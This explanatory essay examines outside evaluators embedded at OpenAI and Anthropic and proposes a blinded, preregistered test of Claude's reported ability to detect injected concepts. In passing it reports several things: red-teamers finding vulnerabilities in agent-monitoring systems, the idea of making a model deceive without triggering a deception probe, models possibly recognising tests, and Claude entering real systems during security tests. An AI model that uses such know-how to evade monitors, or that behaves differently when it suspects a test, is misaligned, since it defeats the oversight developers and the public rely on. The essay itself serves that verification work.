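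Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use some of their own tools and tests and read the models' raw written reasoning. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its staff's access is not comparable to an employee's.

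Transluce chooses to refuse payment. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models protects real commercial secrets, but it is a serious restriction because only an embedded evaluator can study those models. If Transluce found a fault in a model that OpenAI had not released, the board's committee would receive the full account, but the public would not. Under the same terms at Anthropic, an outsider could have confirmed the explanation of the Russian replies but been unable to publish the result. OpenAI's 2025 contracts already treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

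### Goodfire

Goodfire is the only organization OpenAI engaged specifically to study what happens inside its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing the main purpose as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". OpenAI's own researchers will use the results to make safety improvements.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Goodfire's work with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. The description of the work supports his view, because it includes no claim for Goodfire to confirm or refute. Apollo, by contrast, will test four stated claims, such as that training did not encourage subversion, and has promised to report its conclusions. Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings" along the way, so readers might hear about the faults it helped to fix but not those it couldn't explain. Goodfire also has a commercial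 reason to please OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Goodfire's position can also be read more favourably. It reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way, which is at least some evidence that it wants to stay separate. It brings its own tools, so it is less likely to repeat the errors of OpenAI's researchers. It has also tested Anthropic's circuit-tracing method.

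Debugging can be a demanding test of an interpretability finding. Suppose Goodfire traces a fault to one batch of training data, and OpenAI retrains the model without that batch. If the fault remains, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete, and OpenAI's engineers will want to know that.

Goodfire's work is still better described as contract work. Its tools may make its errors independent of OpenAI's, but Goodfire keeps its commercial interest, and if only OpenAI sees a successful repair, no one else can treat it as confirmation. OpenAI could change this fairly easily by naming a claim about its models' internals in advance, such as how often the activation probes in its monitoring system miss bad behaviour, and committing to let Goodfire publish the result whatever it is.

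### Reviews that only read the evidence

Some outside assessments involve no experiments. In what OpenAI calls a methodology review, outsiders read about the company's methods and results and recommend improvements. OpenAI used one in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. The company's researchers had fine-tuned models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI considered this work too demanding for most outsiders to repeat.

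METR took part in the review and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted. METR's table lists eight, probably because METR classed the ninth as only partly addressed. The review led OpenAI to rerun all the models on a corrected version of a biology test, because the earlier version had overestimated their performance. OpenAI also added training data closer to the test.

But OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. When METR asked what score would count as "High" capability, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had registered them. Private pre-registration may keep OpenAI's researchers from fooling themselves, but outsiders can't check it.

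METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the work. OpenAI required METR to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. Reviewers caught the changed outcomes in Study 329 by comparing the trial's plan with the published paper. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason to keep its drafts confidential, but a general rule that drafts are secret would hide changes like those in Study 329.

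METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have relied mostly on documents. For the first, in October 2025, METR used internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, it received an unredacted copy of the report and other materials. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed that last review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

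Reviewers can sometimes find a weak argument just by reading a report. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey whose size and wording made it poor evidence about the overall level of risk.

A developer can discover its own mistakes just by preparing material for outside evaluators. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude got into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

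Apparently nobody has yet rerun an interpretability result under any of these arrangements. METR's reanalysis at Anthropic concerned benchmark scores, and the risk-report reviewers judged evidence that Anthropic had produced. A rerun would be useful because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Some of the evidence on that question comes from interpretability tools such as the natural language autoencoder.

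Embedded outsiders have run other kinds of experiment successfully. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. A vulnerability is good evidence because the developer can try the attack itself. The same approach would work on a monitor that reads activations. If outsiders could make a model deceive someone without triggering its deception probe, they would have found a limit of an interpretability claim, and nobody would have to trust their judgment.

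### The pressure to agree

Outside evaluators with full access may still be reluctant to write an unfavorable report. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. The European Commission also has legal powers over AI developers, whereas METR needs Anthropic's invitation.

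Gyges also points to personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up the audit. During the Anthropic study, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict.

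Evaluators' need for access is probably a bigger threat to their independence than their need for money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but no donor can give it access to Claude. In the Anthropic study, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

A simple calculation suggests that this kind of pressure can do more damage than an open veto. Suppose that an evaluator reaches a favourable conclusion about 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A favourable report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the developer vetoes some unfavourable reports, the favourable ones are still worth 4.5, because the veto doesn't change how the evaluator reached them. But suppose instead that the evaluator turns a fraction $s$ of its unfavourable conclusions into favourable ones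 to stay on good terms. The multiplier becomes

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1s}{0.2 + 0.8s}$$

which is only about 2.3 when $s$ is a quarter. A claim that started with a 30% chance of being true would rise to about 50% instead of 66%. The numbers are invented, and a veto does harm in other ways, since the public may never learn about the claims that failed. Announcing each assessment before it starts reduces that harm because a missing report then becomes conspicuous. Apollo and Transluce have both done this.

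METR's record suggests that it doesn't soften its conclusions very much. It has said publicly that one Anthropic report was inadequate, that another may have missed a crossed threshold, and that Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, as Gyges says, but METR would then be free to say so, which gives it some influence as long as the public pays attention.

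### What employees can tell an evaluator

Conversations with employees are often the quickest way to learn what a paper left out, such as the layers or prompts that didn't work. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it (a company attestation) or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

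The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it gives OpenAI a good deal of control over a check on selective publication. If a researcher mentioned that the team had tried 20 probes and reported one, Apollo would need either the records of the other 19 or a signed statement from OpenAI, which had chosen not to report them.

Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots," she said. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad,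 a manager at OpenAI, said the assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Employees may be cautious anyway. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

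Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. Under either account, an employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a failed experiment now has a reason to ask for permission first. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. A clear written list of what employees may tell an embedded evaluator would help both sides and take OpenAI very little effort.

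### Standards and deadlines

In a September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, set out its conditions for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Forum wants evaluators to have the same access as a company's internal assessors and to be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation. The Forum also wants each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities. These conditions would benefit the Forum's members and also anyone trying to confirm a finding.

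OpenAI's pilots meet some of these criteria. The company chose four organisations with different skills, and Transluce can go to the board's committee. But the pilots give much less access than the criteria require. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they do not fulfil Altman's promise, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. The closest is probably AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the minimum conditions evaluators work under. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare a report on Claude with one on GPT and see which evaluator had less freedom. This would make restrictions harder to overlook, though it would not make a restricted evaluator independent.

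Political pressure may bring in more evaluators quickly. In September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start before anyone has settled what they should measure. An audit of internal controls also need not include experiments on a model's internals.

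The OpenAI pilots will take longer to produce results. Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January, and Transluce plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027. Apollo's four-month pilot will probably end in March.

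## What would a full confirmation of one finding look like?

Lindsey's claim that Claude can detect injected concepts would be a good first finding for outsiders to confirm. The method is public and needs little access to the model, and work on open models has already produced several rival explanations to test. Singh and colleagues used open models because the model Lindsey studied is not accessible outside Anthropic. The design below is original and borrows from physics and clinical trials, but nobody has tried it.

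### A claim that can fail

The statement that Claude can sometimes detect injected concepts is almost impossible to refute, because a single success in a thousand trials would support it. A testable version needs a number and a fixed set-up:

> When a program injects the vector for a randomly drawn common noun into Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer and strength fixed in advance, the model reports an injected thought and then names the right concept in more than 5% of trials.

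Lindsey saw no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. A success rate above 5% would therefore be hard to attribute to false positives, and 5% is still far below the 20% that Lindsey reported.

The claim specifies common nouns because the choice of words affects the result. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so anyone who wanted a positive result could fill the list with them. The list should also leave out words the model tends to guess without an injection. A version of Claude Opus 4 with less training to refuse most often named "apple" and "elephant" when it reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

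OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also recommends starting with the claim, stating what the set-up was designed to test, and reporting the evidence that the result is valid. The playbook covers claims about what a model can do, how well safeguards hold and how models compare. A footnote leaves claims about misalignment and propensities for later work, although interpretability findings often support such claims. But detecting an injection is an ability, so the advice on capabilities applies. Evaluators should use the strongest credible set-up, because a weak one can hide an ability the model has.

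### Fixing the model and the analysis

Anthropic would publish a fingerprint of the Opus 4.1 weights and reproduce some of Lindsey's original results to show that it had loaded the right version. The outside teams would then run practice trials on Lindsey's 50 published words to debug their code and choose a layer and strength. They could not count these trials as evidence.

Next, the teams would register all their choices. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a useful template for language model experiments. It covers the exact prompts and sampling settings, what counts as a valid answer, what happens to invalid answers, and how many of them would end the test.

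Such details can decide the result. Macar and colleagues found that calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report apples. How the team treats incoherent answers matters even more. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are incoherent and two of the other five are successes. The success rate is 2% if the incoherent answers count as failures and 40% if the team leaves them out. The registration should specify that they count as failures, as they did in Lindsey's work.

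Registering an experiment on an existing model is a weak safeguard, because somebody can run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Thomas and colleagues propose running the registered analysis on the first eligible model released after registration. They tested this with 11 ways of setting up a text-labelling task. Seven gave a false result on the previous model, and six of those seven no longer did so on the first eligible model.

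But a later model can't confirm a claim about Opus 4.1. The unseen words would serve the same purpose, because nobody can run the trials until an intermediary draws the words.

An outside reader also has to compare the final paper with the registration. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study in which only 13% of clinical trials published outcomes that fully matched the registered ones. Software can't replace this reader. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a program written to enforce registration but states that there is no evidence it ever ran.

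### Five kinds of trial

The intermediary's program would draw the words and mix five kinds of trial in a random order. Each team would run 200 trials of each kind, 1,000 in total, and grade the answers without knowing which kind of trial each came from.

| Kind of trial | What the program does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real, continuous | Injects a concept and keeps the injection on during the answer | The original claim |
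| Real, stopped | Injects a concept but stops before the answer begins | Whether the injection simply pushes the model to say the word |
| Random | Injects a random vector that disrupts the model about as much | Whether any disturbance has the same effect |
| Absent | Injects nothing | False positives |
| Strange prompt | Injects nothing, but the prompt pushes the model towards a concept | Whether the model can tell an injection from odd text |

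The random vectors are the hardest part to get right. Researchers usually make them the same length as the real ones, but vectors of the same length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tried to match the disruption instead. This worked for one of eight open models and overshot for a second. The other six got random vectors of a standard length. The teams should do the matching during practice and publish how close they came.

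A random vector has no correct concept for the model to name, so the teams would compare random vectors with concept vectors only on detection, meaning how often the model reports an injected thought of any kind.

### How many trials?

The smallest useful test has to tell a success rate of 20% from one of 5%. Let $X$ be the number of successes in $n$ independent trials, and let the team declare a positive result if $X$ is at least $c$. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect:

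$$P(X \ge c \mid p = 0.05) \le 0.05, \qquad P(X \ge c \mid p = 0.20) \ge 0.90$$

The smallest $n$ that meets both conditions is 38, with $c = 5$, which gives an error rate of 4.0% and power of 90.1%. With 37 trials and the same threshold, the power falls to 88.8%. These figures come from the exact binomial distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual bell-curve approximation in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

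Thirty-eight trials would be enough if the true rate were 20%, but the 20% figure came from the best of many settings and is probably too high. If the true rate is 10%, a team running 38 trials would have only a 33% chance of a positive result. A negative result would also be very weak evidence against the finding, because four successes in 38 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%.

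The comparison with random vectors needs far more data. Lindsey found a rate of 9% for strong random vectors, and distinguishing 20% from 9% with the same error and power takes about 190 trials of each kind, so the design uses 200.

With 200 trials, the teams can also define a negative result properly:

- **Positive:** at least 16 successes. A true rate of 5% would produce this many only 4.4% of the time.
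- **Negative:** 12 or fewer. A true rate of 10%, half of what Lindsey reported, would produce so few only 3.2% of the time.
- **Inconclusive:** 13 to 15.

A true rate of 10% would now give a positive result 86% of the time.

### Why the number of concepts matters more

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but repeated trials on the same concept are not. Macar and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of 500 concepts in Gemma. The model never detected 63 of the concepts, including "silk" and "mirrors", but detected 55 others, such as "garlic", at least 90% of the time.

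The correlation $\rho$ between trials on the same concept is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between concepts. Gemma's average detection rates were 66.1% for the 242 more detectable concepts and 8.8% for the other 258, or about 36.5% overall, so

$$\rho \ge \frac{0.484 \times 0.516 \times (0.661 - 0.088)^2}{0.365 \times 0.635} \approx 0.35$$

The true value is higher because this estimate ignores differences within each group. With a correlation of 0.35, the correction used for the 400 Llama trials gives the number of independent trials to which 1,000 trials are equivalent.

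| Concepts | Trials on each | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 28 |
| 100 | 10 | 241 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

However often the teams repeat $k$ concepts, the effective number of trials can't exceed $k/\rho$. For ten concepts this limit is about 29, which is below even the 38 trials of the smallest test. Claude's correlation may differ from Gemma's, but correlation between repeated trials is a common problem in AI evaluation. According to *evalci* (2026), which draws on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), allowing for repeated samples of the same item can more than triple the standard error.

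Using each concept once is simplest. If the program draws every word at random, each trial has the same chance of success, which is the average over the whole list, so the binomial calculation needs no correction even if Claude always detects some concepts and never detects others. Each team would need 400 words for the two kinds of real injection, which is feasible, since Lederman and Mahowald used 821. A team that repeats concepts should calculate a success rate for each concept and treat each rate as a single data point.

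### Making a negative result informative

A negative result is useful only if the experiment could have detected the ability. Ferrara's study is a good example to follow. In more than 78,000 measurements on open models, it found no sign that the models could report changes to their own computation. The chance that a model gave a higher detection score to a trial with a change than to one without averaged 50.07%, compared with 50% for guessing.

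Ferrara then ruled out two simple explanations for the negative result. A model trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials under the same procedure, so the procedure could detect the ability. A simple probe also detected from the activations whether there had been a change, with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another, so the information was available to report. Ferrara also used an equivalence test, which puts a limit on how large a missed effect could be. However, the models had at most 15 billion weights, so the result provides little evidence about Claude.

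For Opus 4.1, the teams would need a similar positive control. Macar and colleagues found one that requires fairly few resources. They trained a single vector that is always added to Gemma's activations and makes it more likely to report injections. On 100 concepts absent from the training, detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false positives. Anthropic could train such a vector for Opus 4.1. If the model still reported nothing with the vector in place, the teams would suspect a fault in the experimental setup before they doubted the claim.

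Some of the other hazards the playbook lists also apply here. Claude may refuse to discuss its "thoughts" at all, which would look like a failure to detect them. Contamination, where the model has already seen the test, is a smaller problem because Opus 4.1 is older than Lindsey's paper and can't have trained on it.

### Two teams and one unblinding

Each team would write its own code, use its own graders and receive its own set of words. The teams would not communicate until both had given their final grades to the intermediary, who would then release both keys at once.

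| Result | What it would show about the claim | What it would show about the rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams positive, with few reports in the three control conditions | The finding holds for new words and new graders | Lucky words, generous grading and a reaction to any disturbance become unlikely |
| Both positive, but only while the injection stays on | The model may notice something, but naming the concept adds no evidence | The injection probably pushes the model to say the word |
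| One positive, one not | Little until the teams find the reason | Could be chance, or a choice that only one team made |
| Both negative, with a successful positive control | The 20% rate does not hold for new words and may have come from the original choice of words, setting or grader | There is little left to explain |
| Positive for random vectors too | The model reacts to a disturbance, whether or not it has a meaning | Fits an anomaly detector, or an injection that just makes the model less sure of "no" |
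| Positive for strange prompts too | The model can't tell an injection from odd text | Supports Singh and colleagues' view that it senses irregularity in general |

If the true rate were 5%, both teams would get a positive result by luck about 0.2% of the time. That figure assumes their errors are independent, but both teams would still depend on Anthropic's server.

The teams could split even if neither made a mistake. If the true rate is 10%, exactly one of the two teams will get a positive result about a quarter of the time. The registration should therefore include a rule for handling a split. One good option would be for each team to run the other's code on a reserve of unused words. If each team then got the other's original result, the cause would be a difference in method.

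Distinguishing between the two explanations for a positive result with random vectors requires a further test. The server could return the probability of "yes" for unrelated questions during an injection, as in *Introspection or entropy?*. If that probability rose equally on every question, it would suggest that the injection had just made the model less sure of "no".

Even the best result would not show how Claude detects injections. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do so reliably just by reporting an injection whenever its activations became unusually large. Few people would call that introspection. Finding out whether Claude does more than this would require studying its circuits, as Macar and colleagues did with Gemma, and that would take much deeper access to the model.

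### Publishing whatever happens

The teams could publish the study as a registered report. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and, if the plan is good enough, promises to publish the paper whatever the result. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. The researchers may add unplanned analyses if they label them as such, but they need the editor's permission to change the plan.

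*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles from the same outlets. The main result was negative in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the ordinary articles. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

AI research has barely adopted preregistration. A workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried registered reports in 2020, and a successor followed. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI venues don't require researchers to register experiments, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that venues encourage or require it.

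Journals can be slow, and Anthropic releases new models every few months, so the intermediary could appoint reviewers itself and set a deadline for posting the results publicly, such as 60 days after unblinding. Anthropic could comment on the draft and ask for the removal of details that would help someone steal the model, but it could not remove a success rate or delay publication.

### Who pays, and why would a developer agree?

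Computing would be a minor expense. Lindsey sampled about 100 tokens of each answer, so 2,000 trials, including the prompts, would come to roughly half a million tokens, the length of four or five novels. Most of the money would pay for people's time. If each team's part took as much work as METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic, the two teams together would need a little over one person-year. Anthropic's engineers would also have to build the interface, which later studies could reuse.

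The teams should not depend on Anthropic for their fees. A common fund supported by several developers, governments and charities could pay them. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes partnerships in which a funder and a journal consider the same proposal together. Such a partnership would suit confirmation work because a team would know from the start that it had both the money and a publication.

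The choice of findings matters as much as the funding. Developers will offer the findings they are surest of if they get to choose, and critics will pick the weakest, so the intermediary could keep a list of every claim about model internals that a developer cites as safety evidence and draw from it at random. A developer could refuse on security grounds, but the intermediary would publish the refusal.

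A developer gives up a lot by agreeing to this, since it can't withdraw after seeing the result, but that commitment is also what would make a positive result valuable. Regulators and customers have little reason to trust a company's account of its own model, and companies that have promised to hire outside auditors will need evidence those auditors can accept. A developer that builds monitors on its findings also needs to know which findings are wrong. But a developer that privately doubts a finding has good reason to refuse, so voluntary confirmations will probably make the field look more reliable than it is.

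Anthropic would risk relatively little by having the introspection claim tested. Lindsey already calls the ability "highly unreliable", so a negative result would be only mildly embarrassing.

### A cheaper version

Anthropic could run a much smaller test with one outside partner. The partner would draw 114 words at random and assign 38 each to trials with a real injection, a random injection and no injection. In the last two groups, the words would serve only as labels. Anthropic's engineers would run the trials without speaking to the graders. The partner would grade the answers blind and publish the result, whatever it was.

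This version keeps the fixed claim, the unseen words, the single trial per word and the promise to publish. It has no second team or positive control, and it is much less able to distinguish between rival explanations. Five successes would be good evidence that the rate is above 5%, but four or fewer would be inconclusive. If the model reported no thoughts in the 38 absent trials, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 7.6%.

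Once the code existed, repeating the test on each new Claude model would cost very little. Researchers who spent the summer of 2026 replicating AI safety papers have proposed something similar for the whole field. After each model release, a trusted student would rerun selected experiments overnight, usually for less than $5,000 per paper, and the group would publish even the dull results. They would start with papers they had already replicated, because other researchers' code is often incomplete. Their plan depends on ordinary access to the models, so it could include concept injection only if developers offered that as a service.

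Contamination becomes a problem again with new models, because they were probably trained on text about the experiment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues sharply raised detection in one open model by including the abstract of Lindsey's paper in the prompt, so training on the paper might have a similar effect. A newer Claude could therefore score higher because its training data included text about introspection. The teams could reword the prompt and draw new words, but they couldn't undo the model's training on the paper. They could at least register the analysis before the new model's release, as Thomas and colleagues suggest, so that nobody could adjust it to suit that model.
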